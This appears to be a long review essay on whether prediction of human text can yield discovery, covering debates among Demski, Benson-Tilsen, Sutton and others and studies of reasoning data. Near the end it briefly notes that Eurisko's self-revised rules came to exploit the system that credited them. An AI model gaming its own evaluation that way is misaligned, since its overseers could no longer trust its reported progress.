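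Pretraining is limited by what people can write in large quantities. Preference tuning raises the limit to what people can recognize as better, since a reader can often tell that one proof is clearer than another without being able to write either. In practice, preference tuning falls short of that limit, because raters work quickly and the model trained to predict their ratings learns their judgement imperfectly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raises the limit again, to tasks a program can check. Demski hopes that reasoning habits learned on those tasks will carry over to other tasks.

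The first ceiling is only approximate, since the chess models played better than the players whose games they were trained on. But the general pattern supports the middle view, because on this account a model gets beyond what people can write through the training added after pretraining.

Demski then asked how far this could go without a fundamentally new kind of AI. One possible limit is the *deductive closure* of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from what people already know, taken together. Suppose one paper proves that a puzzle can be turned into a scheduling problem, and another gives a fast method for solving that problem. Together they imply a fast way to solve the puzzle, even if nobody has read both papers. A model that has learned the whole literature is well placed to combine the two results.

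The *inductive closure* adds whatever can be inferred from patterns in that knowledge. Demski's example is an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained models only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function. The models could sometimes write the function's code. If the training examples showed 2 giving 7 and 5 giving 16, the model might state that the function multiplies by 3 and adds 1, even though none of the examples contained that rule. A system could alternate between deducing new facts and finding patterns in them. Benson-Tilsen objected that the experiment shows a model attaching a label to a concept it already has, rather than forming a new one.

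Deductive closure is a very high ceiling in mathematics, since it includes every theorem that follows from the accepted axioms. Finding those theorems is hard. If each step offers ten plausible moves, there are $10^{30}$ possible 30-step arguments, too many for any computer to try. So the closure describes what a system could reach with a good enough search, but not how to guide that search.

Demski doubted whether models could get close to even this limit. They explained category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, without a flaw he could find, but made basic mistakes once his questions departed from the textbook. When he asked for proofs of new theorems, they often assumed what they were supposed to prove. He compared them to students who have memorized the book without doing the exercises. He suspected the cause was training that rewards giving people what they ask for over admitting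 uncertainty. His examples predate much progress. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry.

Another participant in the debate objected that Demski could keep proposing fixes for each weakness without ever reaching the end of the list. Demski answered that developers can fail and try again as often as they like, so they don't need a complete theory of intelligence in advance, especially if models become good enough to help find the remaining problems. This is a reasonable defence of trial and error, but it assumes that trial and error can solve the remaining problems.

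### A small core or many small programs

Karpathy told Patel that pretraining gives a model knowledge and, separately, small internal algorithms such as those behind in-context learning. He wants to keep the algorithms and remove most of the knowledge, leaving what he calls a *cognitive core*. It could solve problems and look things up when needed. He guesses that a billion weights could be enough, which is under 1% of the number in the largest K2-Horizon model. Patel thought the core might be even smaller.

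He would remove knowledge because he thinks it can get in the way. When he built nanochat, a simple program for training a chatbot, he wrote his own routine for coordinating several processors. The coding models he used kept trying to replace it with the standard one, because most code in their training data used that. He suspects that today's models need to be so large mainly because the internet is full of junk and much of their capacity goes into memorizing it.

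At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on training an agent, without pretraining, to use web pages by trying keyboard and mouse actions and receiving rewards. It almost never earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now train such agents successfully by starting from language models. Many other things improved in between, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but it is what one would expect if pretraining supplies the parts that reinforcement learning needs. Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution" because it is a practical way to reach a starting point for other learning.

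In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, recorded in 2024, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen instead described intelligence as a search over Turing machines, an idealized form of computer program. In his view there is "no general master algorithm", just a huge number of small solutions to particular problems, which a brain or a network recombines to handle something new. A more intelligent system has the computing power to search through more programs for longer. As evidence, he said that one can usually extract from a large model a small one that does a particular task equally well, and that there is no single spot in the brain where damage destroys fluid intelligence.

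Neither observation rules out a general procedure, since a network could use one in every task even if it were spread across many parts of the network. If Karpathy is right, developers could remove most of a model's knowledge and it would still reason well, whereas on Branwen's account much of the reasoning would go too, because it consists of the special cases. Branwen's account also requires more assembly, since a system with thousands of small solutions has to find the right ones each time.

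### The last step that stays unsolved

Thane Ruthenis raised the most direct objection to the middle view in *A Bear Case* (2025). Ruthenis argues that models still haven't learned to recognize good ideas, even though they seem to have nearly all the other pieces they need and this one has seemed easy to add since GPT-3.5, "or perhaps GPT-2". Ruthenis thinks people overlook this because they choose the good ideas themselves. Someone brainstorming with a model picks out the promising suggestion and asks for more, then credits the model with the result. On this account, a model left to itself would pick the right idea no more often than chance.

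Such a small contribution could matter a great deal. Choosing one idea out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, so a person who makes five such choices in a row supplies about 50 bits. A model choosing at random would get all five right about once in $10^{15}$ attempts, so a project that depends on all five would almost certainly fail without that person.

If a verifier can confirm each choice before the model makes the next one, the same arithmetic gives an average of about 5,000 attempts, which a computer can easily make. The model then doesn't need good taste, because the verifier identifies the right choices. So Ruthenis's objection is much weaker in fields where the intermediate steps can be checked easily. It is strongest where results take years to judge, or where the important choice is which question to ask. Branwen similarly expects that choosing among proposals from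 AI systems will be the last part of his work to be automated.

Ruthenis expected that longer reasoning would probably not solve mathematics, and said that the other predictions might fail if it did. A later 2025 post, *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, argues that even solving mathematics this way wouldn't require new ideas. A model can keep far more theorems available than a person can, so it can often use an obscure result where a mathematician would have to invent something. The post contrasts deciding whether a formal statement is true with inventing category theory or information theory. That distinction is reasonable, but it means that a growing list of proved theorems could never settle the dispute.

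### What the view predicts

The middle view risks becoming impossible to test, because its defenders can attribute any success to the parts that prediction supplies and any failure to how those parts were assembled. But it makes some predictions that the other two views don't.

If pretraining supplies the pieces, a base model should sometimes solve problems that it usually fails. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts, and further training should make many of these rare successes reliable. Failure in all 500 attempts would be weaker evidence against the view, since a solution might need several pieces that rarely occur together. Reinforcement learning should also achieve far less when it starts from an untrained network than from a base model. If it did equally well, predicting human text would not be an important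 source of the pieces.

A search built around a model should find things that the model doesn't find when prompted many times, and should do much better than a search that makes random changes. It should keep making progress longest where the verifier is hard to fool and the range of possible tasks keeps growing. If such searches kept stalling even there, that would suggest that important parts were missing. But if a model with only pretraining could carry out a long programme of original research, the first view would be right and further training and search would be unnecessary.

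Finally, the first discoveries should come from combining known ideas in fields where results can be checked reliably. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* sorts the AI results up to August 2026 into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques, which is roughly what Demski's deductive closure would produce. The harder test is whether systems begin to choose worthwhile questions and introduce concepts that other researchers adopt, without a person selecting the good questions and concepts for them.

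## The case that text records results and leaves out the thinking

Sceptics expect systems trained on human text to fail that harder test, because people rarely write down how they arrived at a good question or a new concept. They argue that prediction may build many parts of an intelligence, but not the ones most needed for discovery.

### What stays off the page

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski's opponent in the 2025 exchange, starts from how hard it is to build a mind. He thinks a strong mind probably needs several separate ideas about how to learn and think, which he calls algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them by varying brains in many ways at once, over a very long time, and selecting changes by how well the whole animal did. If a small genetic change makes a mind work slightly better after 20 years of growing up, evolution can favor it. Most AI training scores single tasks far shorter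 and simpler than a life, so Benson-Tilsen expects it to produce systems that are lopsided compared with evolved minds.

Benson-Tilsen also thinks that researchers have found few of these ideas so far, and that a program won't contain them by luck. Defenders of prediction can reply that researchers needn't invent the ideas if training can extract them from the writing of people whose brains already use them. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this would settle a lot if it were true, but he sees no reason to believe it. Nearly all mathematicians tidy up the route to a discovery or leave it out of their writing. He names Pólya, Hadamard and Gromov as exceptions because they wrote about how mathematicians think. Even they could not have recorded most of their thinking, since much of thinking consists of small failed ideas that people drop almost as soon as they have them.

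A mathematician might consider a proof by induction, sense within two seconds that it will fail, half-remember a lemma from another field, and succeed on the ninth attempt. The published paper would contain only the ninth attempt. No text would record what made the mathematician give up on induction after two seconds rather than two days.

In the comments on his earlier essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), posted as TsviBT, Benson-Tilsen compares learning to think from text with working out the insides of a metal-casting machine from commodity prices. Prices depend on how such machines work, so this is probably possible in theory, but it is a terrible way to learn about the machines.

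The comparison may go too far, because training can push a model to reason even where the text shows no reasoning, as with the list of prime factors. A model that can find the key step of a proof will predict that step better, even if the paper never explains how it was found. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the original process a model can recover.

### Being the origin of an idea

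Benson-Tilsen distinguishes gaining an idea *originarily*, by being its source, from copying it from someone else. An originary idea needn't be new to the world, so someone who reinvents calculus without having heard of it has still gained it originarily. He thinks children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and only afterwards attach the word to it, whereas language models copy the concept from people. In his view, whether a system has general intelligence depends on whether it can gain ideas originarily.

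TsviBT argues that copying matters even when the copy works, because it undermines an inference that people rely on. When someone talks sensibly about category theory, listeners can safely assume that the speaker would also recognize the same structure in an unfamiliar setting, or could change a definition and have some sense of which facts still hold. A language model's fluent sentences don't justify that assumption. The missing abilities are easy to overlook because their absence shows mainly in work that takes a long time and has no clear score.

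In the same essay, Benson-Tilsen describes a "missing update". People saw models do things they had thought required general intelligence, and concluded that the models had a surprising amount of it. He accepts this conclusion but thinks people should also have concluded that those things require less general intelligence than they had thought.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why both conclusions follow. Suppose someone who has never seen a fluent model is 90% sure that fluent writing requires general intelligence, and gives a new model a 2% chance of having it. They also think that if fluency doesn't require general intelligence, a model without it has a 30% chance of becoming fluent. If the new model turns out to be fluent, Bayes' rule raises the chance that it has general intelligence from 2% to about 40%, and lowers the chance that fluency requires general intelligence from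 90% to about 36%. Someone who made only the first change would greatly overestimate the chance that the next fluent model has general intelligence.

Benson-Tilsen later added the example of search engines. With a few keystrokes, a computer that could not write poetry could suddenly display poems as good as those of the American poet Billy Collins. Anyone who didn't know that a person had written them would think the computer had become far more capable. The example is a little unfair to language models, which write new poems, but it shows how copying can produce an impressive result without the ability to create it.

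The difficulty is to say what a model would have to do to prove him wrong. In 2025 he listed three things that he thought models probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

- come up, on their own, with many mathematical concepts as interesting and relevant as those of human mathematicians;
- do insightful science on their own;
- match the models of the time with 300 times less training data.

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture is some evidence against the second prediction. It is less relevant to the first, which is about concepts rather than answers to questions people have already posed.

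A test for concepts also proved hard to design. In 2023 Benson-Tilsen suggested removing everything about angular momentum from a model's training text, then seeing whether the model could reason about it correctly after a few examples. A commenter, Nick Tarleton, later wrote that a good reasoning model would probably notice the relevant quantity by itself after seeing several problems where that quantity was useful. Benson-Tilsen replied that this wouldn't surprise him much either, and that his example was confused. The history of angular momentum is connected to many other ideas, so it isn't clear what the experimenter should remove.

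Benson-Tilsen's central idea still has no agreed test. Demski worries that people will keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't yet do. Benson-Tilsen replies that people judge many things without a precise criterion, such as whether a defendant acted on purpose. He also thinks benchmarks are a poor substitute because they favor short tasks with clear answers.

### What each side has to show

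Demski accepts that a person's writing reveals little about the inner workings of the mind, and that making a model much larger wouldn't turn it into a simulation of the writers' brains. But he doesn't think the text has to record those workings. He thinks the important procedures have to be "available for selection, and selected for", meaning that the network must be able to represent them in a form that training can reach, and the training data must reward having them.

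These two requirements trade off. If a habit of thought takes 400 bits to describe and saves a hundredth of a bit on each page of text, the savings equal the length of the description after 40,000 pages. If a different kind of network needed 4,000 bits to express the same habit, that would take 400,000 pages. A faint trace in the text can therefore be enough if the habit is simple for the network to represent and the trace appears often.

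Demski cites the BabyLM Challenge as evidence that current networks can learn in a human-like way. In the challenge, researchers train models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. With changes to the design and more passes over the data, transformers reached about the level of GPT-2. Demski once thought transformers had to memorize many cases where a person would use one general concept, and he would not have expected this result. Benson-Tilsen replied that the models were still much worse than current ones. The result weakens the claim that transformers need vast amounts of text to learn language, but reaching GPT-2's level doesn't require inventing concepts.

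Demski also needs evidence of selection. He imagines training a model on harder and harder theorems until it can improve only by inventing abstractions as it reasons. This is plausible, but the pressure to invent them comes from reinforcement learning, so the example supports the middle view rather than the claim that prediction is enough.

Even if papers omit the discovery process, Benson-Tilsen still has to explain why later training can't supply it. His main reason is that complicated, working things don't normally appear until someone understands how to make them. Demski answered that, by the same reasoning, the first bridge would have seemed far off even while people were trying to build it. Neither persuaded the other, although at the end of the exchange Demski lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI-driven intelligence explosion before 2030 from about 50% to about 30%.

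### Knowledge from an agent's own experience

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, would object even to a complete record of human thinking, because it would be a record of somebody else's experience. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, titled *Richard Sutton*, he said that language models imitate people who have a model of the world, which isn't the same as having one. He said they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

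Sutton thinks of an agent's life as a stream of sensations, actions and rewards. To him, knowledge consists of claims about that stream, such as what will follow a certain action. An agent can test a claim by acting, and correct it if the result is unexpected. With temporal-difference learning, a method Sutton developed, rewards can guide learning even when they are years away, because the agent also learns to predict its eventual success. If a founder's estimate of her company's chance of success rises from 5% to 8% when she signs a customer, the increase reinforces whatever led to the signing.

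A language model has no such goal in the outside world, so in his view there is no right thing for it to say. He therefore rejects even the middle view's claim that pretraining gives reinforcement learning a good starting point.

This goes too far, because human text includes many reports of experiments, and predicting those means predicting what happened. Patel also pointed out that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model a goal. Sutton conceded that this works in mathematics, where the rules are known in advance, but insisted that an agent has to act in the physical world to learn the consequences of its actions there.

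David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton predicted in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents would gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from experience. They judged that the knowledge available from human data was "rapidly approaching a limit" in mathematics, coding and science, as quoted in Crouse's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (2025). Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026).

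Their best evidence is AlphaZero. It learned without human games and became stronger than AlphaGo, which had started by learning from them. But a game program can practise millions of times under exact rules. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said the field had no examples of systems that learn a model of their world and then plan with it. MuZero, which DeepMind trained on Atari games, seems to be a counterexample. Javed, who co-founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, made the narrower point that no system plans with abstractions it has discovered for itself.

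Sutton and Javed also reject synthetic data as a way around the limits of human text. They argue that the world is so much bigger than any agent that no dataset or simulator can cover it. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation like a bat, an expert first has to work out what data would teach it, but a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need the expert. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers keep correcting those simulators when they don't match real driving, and asked why the agent shouldn't do this itself.

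In this interview Sutton was friendlier to language models, calling them an amazing scientific breakthrough and putting fluent use of language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". Javed had no objection to pretraining itself, only to a model's weights no longer changing afterwards, a problem the AI researcher Steven Byrnes has also raised. Javed's position is close to the middle view, except that he would train a new model from scratch, with algorithms that also learn how to learn.

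### Sceptics who disagree with one another

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, agrees with Sutton that an agent must be able to predict the effects of its actions. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that it should do this by predicting an abstract description of the future from an abstract description of the present, rather than by predicting raw data. Nobody can predict how every leaf in a video of a tree will move, and a model trained to do so wastes capacity on details that don't matter. An abstract description can leave those details out. The agent then plans by trying out actions inside the model.

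LeCun has also argued that generating text one token at a time is bound to go wrong. If each token has an independent chance $e$ of making the answer wrong, an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. With a 1% error rate, that is 37% after 100 tokens and 0.7% after 500. This assumes that errors are independent and permanent, but a reasoning model can notice a mistake and start again. His argument about leaves also applies less well to text, because the people who wrote it have already left out most of the irrelevant detail.

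The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik is more positive about what text provides. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) compares language models to writing, printing and libraries, which pass on what people already know. Children imitate too, but they also explore and experiment to find out what is true. In one test, people and models had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The ruler was the object most associated with a compass, but the teapot had a round base to trace. Children and adults usually chose the teapot, and the language models of the time did so less often. The test is easy by current standards, so it is more useful for illustrating the difference between imitating and exploring than for measuring today's models.

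Gopnik and Sutton disagree about how much imitation contributes to human intelligence. She treats cultural transmission as one of the two main achievements of human learning. He told Patel that infants don't learn by imitation and that language is "a small veneer" over abilities people share with squirrels. Patel brought up Arctic seal hunting, which takes so many steps that no one could work them all out alone. Sutton agreed that people copy such skills but still considered this a small addition to trial and error. If Gopnik is right, a model trained on text has acquired something much more valuable than Sutton allows.

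LeCun and Sutton both want agents that learn a model of the world and plan with it, but LeCun expects them to learn most of the model by observation and gives reward a minor role. Benson-Tilsen doubts that experience is what's missing. His 2023 essay lists self-play and continual learning among the things people wrongly expect to be the last step to general intelligence, and he thinks that what AlphaZero learned is narrow. The sceptics' agreement that text isn't enough is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because each would expect some of the others' remedies to fail.

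### Creating a concept and knowing that it is worth keeping

In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Yuan Cao and Haiqian Yang argue that almost all training data shows people using concepts rather than inventing them. A physics text, for example, uses entropy as an established idea and seldom shows what physicists could not express before they had it. Cao and Yang argue that a system trained on such data can recombine the concepts it has inherited but has trouble creating new ones and keeping them for later use, a difficulty they call the *vocabulary gap*. They ask whether a model with no mathematical training could look at five apples, seven chairs and three people and form the concept of number.

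Any new word shortens the description of something, so they need a way to tell useful concepts from mere labels. Let $F$ be a family of tasks and $B$ a limit on how much searching the system can do. Write $L^B_{\mathcal L}(f)$ for the length of the shortest solution to task $f$ that the system can find within that limit using language $\mathcal L$, and count the length as infinite if it finds none. A new concept $\pi$, which costs $L_{\mathcal L}(\pi)$ to define, turns the language into $\mathcal L'$. It has to meet two conditions:

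$$L_{\mathcal L}(\pi)+\sum_{f\in F}L^B_{\mathcal L'}(f)\;<\;\sum_{f\in F}L^B_{\mathcal L}(f)$$

$$L^B_{\mathcal L}(f)=\infty \ \text{ and } \ L^B_{\mathcal L'}(f)<\infty \quad \text{for some tasks } f \text{ in } F$$

The first requires the concept to save more, over the whole family of tasks, than it takes to define. The second requires it to make some previously impossible tasks possible.

Suppose a shopkeeper's program can only add, and has to find formulas for the total price of several identical items. Four items at price $a$ cost $a+a+a+a$, which is seven symbols. The program can find formulas of up to 30 symbols. Defining multiplication takes 20 symbols, and after that every formula takes three, such as $a\times 4$.

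| Number of items | Symbols with addition only | Symbols with multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 11 | 3 |
| 8 | 15 | 3 |
| 12 | 23 | 3 |
| 40 | 79, too long to find | 3 |

The first four tasks take 56 symbols with addition. With multiplication they take 32, including 20 to define it, which saves 24 symbols. Multiplication also makes the 40-item task feasible, which meets the second condition.

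The example leaves the last task out of the first sum because including it would make the right-hand side of the first condition infinite. Any concept that made every task solvable would then pass, however long its definition. The first condition is a useful test only if it compares tasks the system could already solve.

The *verifier gap* is the difficulty of judging a concept before its benefits appear. If the program had met only the six-item task, using multiplication would have taken 23 symbols instead of 11, and a strict judge would have rejected it. Sometimes the judge only has to wait, as with a drug that needs years of trials. Cao and Yang think the harder cases are those where the concept creates the tasks that justify it. A language with addition but no multiplication can't define a prime number, so no test written in that language could measure multiplication's value for number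 theory.

Cao and Yang suggest keeping some apparently useless concepts for a while and letting a system revise its own tests. The second idea caused trouble in Eurisko, an early discovery program by Douglas Lenat. Eurisko could change its own rules for deciding what was worth pursuing, and some of the rules ended up exploiting the system that gave them credit. Cao and Yang therefore want real outcomes to override a system's provisional judgements once those outcomes are known.

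They conclude that no current general system can both invent lasting concepts across fields and revise the standards for judging them. They have not tested this with an experiment. Part of the problem may also be avoidable under their own definition, because a machine that can search much further than people can might need fewer new concepts to reach the same results. For example, if the shopkeeper's program could search formulas of up to 80 symbols, it would solve all five tasks by addition, and multiplication would no longer meet the second condition.

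## Can the process of discovery be recovered from finished text?

Researchers can test part of the sceptics' case by looking at what models learn from their training text. A model might learn only conclusions, or it might also learn methods that people wrote out in full, such as the steps of long division. Discovery also needs checking and abandoned attempts, which authors usually leave out.

### Which documents an answer depends on

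Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the pretraining documents behind a model's answers. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Ideally they would have removed one document, retrained the model and seen whether its answer became less likely. Nobody can do that for millions of documents, so they estimated the effect with an *influence function*:

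$$I(d) = -\nabla_\theta f^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(d)$$

Here $L(d)$ is the model's loss on document $d$, and $f$ is the log-probability of the model's answer. Training on the document pushes the weights in the direction $-\nabla_\theta L(d)$. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the total training loss rises as the weights move, so multiplying by its inverse moves the weights further in directions where the loss rises gently. Multiplying by $\nabla_\theta f$ then gives the resulting increase in the log-probability of the answer. A score of 1 means the document makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

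Scoring every pretraining document for one question would take about as much compute as pretraining, so the team used a sample of 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens, and 80 questions per model. Half of the questions were about facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and half required reasoning. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller one also did arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations.

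If a model answers by looking things up, documents containing the answer should be among the most influential. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger one's. For reasoning questions, the answer turned up there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. Yet for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, less influential documents in the sample contained results of the steps needed to reach the answer.

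The same documents tended to influence the answers to all questions of one type, even when the numbers differed. For questions about slopes, many of these documents explained the formula or put it into code. Control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly didn't show this pattern.

This is good evidence that models learn methods from text and apply them to new numbers. But people often write out the slope formula, so we can learn little from this result about the thinking they leave out. The influence also mostly did not carry over from one type of reasoning to another, which suggests that models learn separate school methods more than a single procedure for many tasks. The most important documents could also be rare ones outside the sample, though Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely because the influential documents they found were so clearly relevant.

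There seems to be no direct replication. In the closest later work, *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) edited a model's training data and retrained the model, which tests cause and effect more directly.

### A rule that no example states

The slope documents explain the method they teach, but no training example explained the unnamed function in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment. The models could still sometimes write the function's code. Many functions fit a single input and output, so a model has to combine several examples to identify the right one. Because those examples aren't in the prompt, the model must have stored something about the function in its weights.

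So a model can recover more from its training data than any one document contains. Benson-Tilsen objected that the model only attached a label to a concept it already had.

The objection is strong for a rule like this one, because any pretrained model's training data includes multiplication, addition and thousands of short functions. If the model has learned 1,000 simple rules, choosing the right one takes only about 10 bits, which a few examples can supply. Demski replies that current models are "a little bit creative, rather than zero creative", and expects this creativity to grow with larger models and deliberate effort.

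The line between naming a concept and forming one is also less clear than the objection assumes, since people build new concepts out of old ones, such as multiplication out of addition. Keeping an inferred rule and using it to build further concepts would be stronger evidence that a model can form concepts than recovering a function's code. A stricter test would use concepts that nobody had named when the training text was written, which is one reason to train models only on text from before a chosen past date.

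### Habits that people seldom write down

Knowing when to check a result or give up on an approach is closer to what the sceptics say is missing. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) studied these habits in two base models with about 3 billion weights each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models played Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

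Both models began with similarly low scores and received the same reinforcement learning, with 250 training steps and four attempts at each problem. After about 30 steps, Qwen started to write much longer answers and became more accurate. It finished at about 60%, while Llama reached 30%.

To find out why, the team used another language model to count four behaviors in the answers:

- *verification*, or checking a result;
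- *backtracking*, or abandoning an approach that isn't working;
- *subgoal setting*, or dividing a problem into manageable steps;
- *backward chaining*, or working back from the target.

Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama even before reinforcement learning, and its scores rose as verification and backtracking became more common. A Llama model with 70 billion weights showed more of these behaviors than the small one but still backtracked little, so a larger model trained on similar text doesn't automatically learn to backtrack often.

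Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show that the behaviors caused the improvement. The team therefore gave Llama a small amount of fine-tuning on Countdown solutions that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display the behaviors. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. When the team replaced the reasoning in those solutions with blanks or meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30–35%, so longer answers alone didn't help.

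Solutions with wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, as long as they showed the right behaviors. Llama seems to have learned a way of searching that it could then use to find correct answers during reinforcement learning.

Claude wrote those examples on request, so they aren't evidence of what human text contains. To study human text, Gandhi and colleagues examined 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages. Verification and backtracking were rare even there. They then selected a set of OpenWebMath pages that contained the behaviors and a control set that contained hardly any. A larger Qwen model rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers.

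Each set contained 8.3 million tokens, less than a millionth of the text used to pretrain the largest K2-Horizon model. Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning after further pretraining on the enriched set, but it improved little after the same training on the control set.

This suggests that mathematical web pages carry traces of how people search for answers, but so few that ordinary pretraining may not make a model search this way regularly. It fits Demski's view that to learn a procedure, a network must be able to represent it and its training must favor it. Llama could already represent backtracking, and a small change in the training data was enough to make it backtrack.

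A language model rewrote the pages and may have added reasoning that wasn't in the originals, which weakens the result as evidence about human text. This is less likely to explain the whole effect because the same model also rewrote the control pages. The study also doesn't trace the sources of Qwen's habits, which could include synthetic text. Countdown is an easy place to learn backtracking because simple arithmetic shows when an attempt has failed, while a mathematician who gives up on induction after two seconds has no such signal.

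Another study indicates that the false starts an author would normally delete can be useful training material. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning data and found that exploratory behavior in long worked solutions consistently improved performance. Earlier researchers had suspected that this behavior was just overthinking.

### Putting the thinking back

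If finished text contains too little thinking, developers can add more, usually by having a language model write out the missing steps. *It's All Training* (2026) used a pretraining collection made entirely of synthetic text, built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Leaving out the reasoning traces lowered scores by up to 10 percentage points on tests of truthfulness and specialist reasoning. The articles supplied the facts in both cases, so the reasoning traces added something beyond those facts.

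But more reasoning data isn't always better. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) tested this with a task in which a model tracks a changing state. The training data showed every change by itself, as an isolated fact, but only some of them inside longer chains of reasoning. A mixture of isolated facts and reasoning could beat either kind of data alone. With longer chains, it could even help to use a larger share of isolated facts, presumably because a long chain fails if the model gets any step wrong.

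Wang and colleagues show that synthetic reasoning data can strongly shape a base model. They worked mainly with Olmo-3-7B, whose training data is public. In its mid-training data, the word "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces. When the researchers started the model's response with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", its accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

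To test whether the training data caused this, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the mid-training text and retrained the model from an earlier point. Scores were lower overall because this training run was shorter. Starting a response with "Chicken" gave 37.2% accuracy, up from 2.4% without the replacement. In a similar experiment, they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose". The instruction "Think duck duck goose" then worked about as well as "Think step by step".

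The opening also changes how the model reasons. The model used phrases about checking its work in 97% of responses that began with "Okay", but in only 5% that began with "To". The most effective openings made the model's internal states more similar to those it had when reading the synthetic traces, and similarity to its states when reading any pretraining source didn't increase comparably. However, "Okay" already helped somewhat before mid-training, so the traces can't be the whole explanation.

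An Olmo-3 base model's habit of checking its work doesn't necessarily come from people's writing. Models that produce synthetic reasoning learned from human text, but some of their habits may come from reinforcement learning instead.

A more ambitious idea is to have the model infer the missing thoughts for itself. Suppose a page says that 17 × 24 = 408. Before predicting the answer, the model writes a private thought $z$, and its reward is the improvement in its prediction of the real text $x$ that follows the context $c$:

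$$r(z) = \log p_\theta(x \mid c, z) - \log p_\theta(x \mid c)$$

Suppose the model, without thinking, gives "408" a probability of 0.02 as the answer to 17 × 24. If it first works out that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, the probability might rise to 0.9. The loss on the answer then falls from 3.91 to 0.11, for a reward of 3.8. Repeating this across many pages would train the model to produce useful thoughts that nobody had written down. This training needs no separate answer key because the text contains the answers.

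The reward favors whatever thought helps to predict the page, even if the author was thinking something else. That may not matter for building a capable system. But a thought that tries induction, fails and then finds the right lemma gets no more reward than one that goes straight to the lemma. The model would learn to recover from mistakes only if it made them itself and needed to correct them. It would also be learning to predict discoveries that people had already made and chosen to publish.

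Bansal and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to copies of a model saved partway through pretraining. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports that this improved reasoning substantially, even fairly early in pretraining. Some of what reinforcement learning needs must therefore form well before a model has read all its text. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning then combines existing skills or only makes them more reliable.

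### Training on data that nobody wrote

All these methods start from human writing, so they can't show that a given ability depends on it. Several teams have run what amounts to a control experiment by training a model on abstract data with no human content. They usually then train it on ordinary text and see what has improved.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used cellular automata, grids of cells that all change at once according to the states of their neighbors. Each grid was 12 by 12, and each cell had ten possible states. Each sequence of grids followed a different rule, set by a small neural network with random weights. To predict the next grid, a model had to infer the rule from the earlier grids.

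After warming up models of up to 3 billion weights on 164 million tokens of this, the team pretrained them on ordinary text. They reached the same loss up to 1.6 times faster than models without the warm-up. They also ended with up to 6% lower *perplexity*, a measure calculated from the loss, which corresponds to about 0.06 lower loss. The warm-up even worked better than one that used 1.6 billion tokens of human text.

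Reasoning improved less consistently. On school mathematics problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a varied set of reasoning tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. The gain on one programming test was small enough to be due to chance.

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, offers a theory of why such data should help at all. Suppose a generator picks program $c$ with probability $p(c)$ and records its output. A perfect predictor $m$ of the generator's data must give any text $x$ at least $p(c)$ times the probability that program $c$ gives it, so

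$$-\log_2 m(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 p_c(x) + \log_2 \frac{1}{p(c)}$$

For a program that the generator picks one time in a million, the extra loss is at most 20 bits. This guarantee is like the one for Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but it covers only programs that the generator can run. It therefore implies little about predicting human writing, unless simple programs capture some of its structure.

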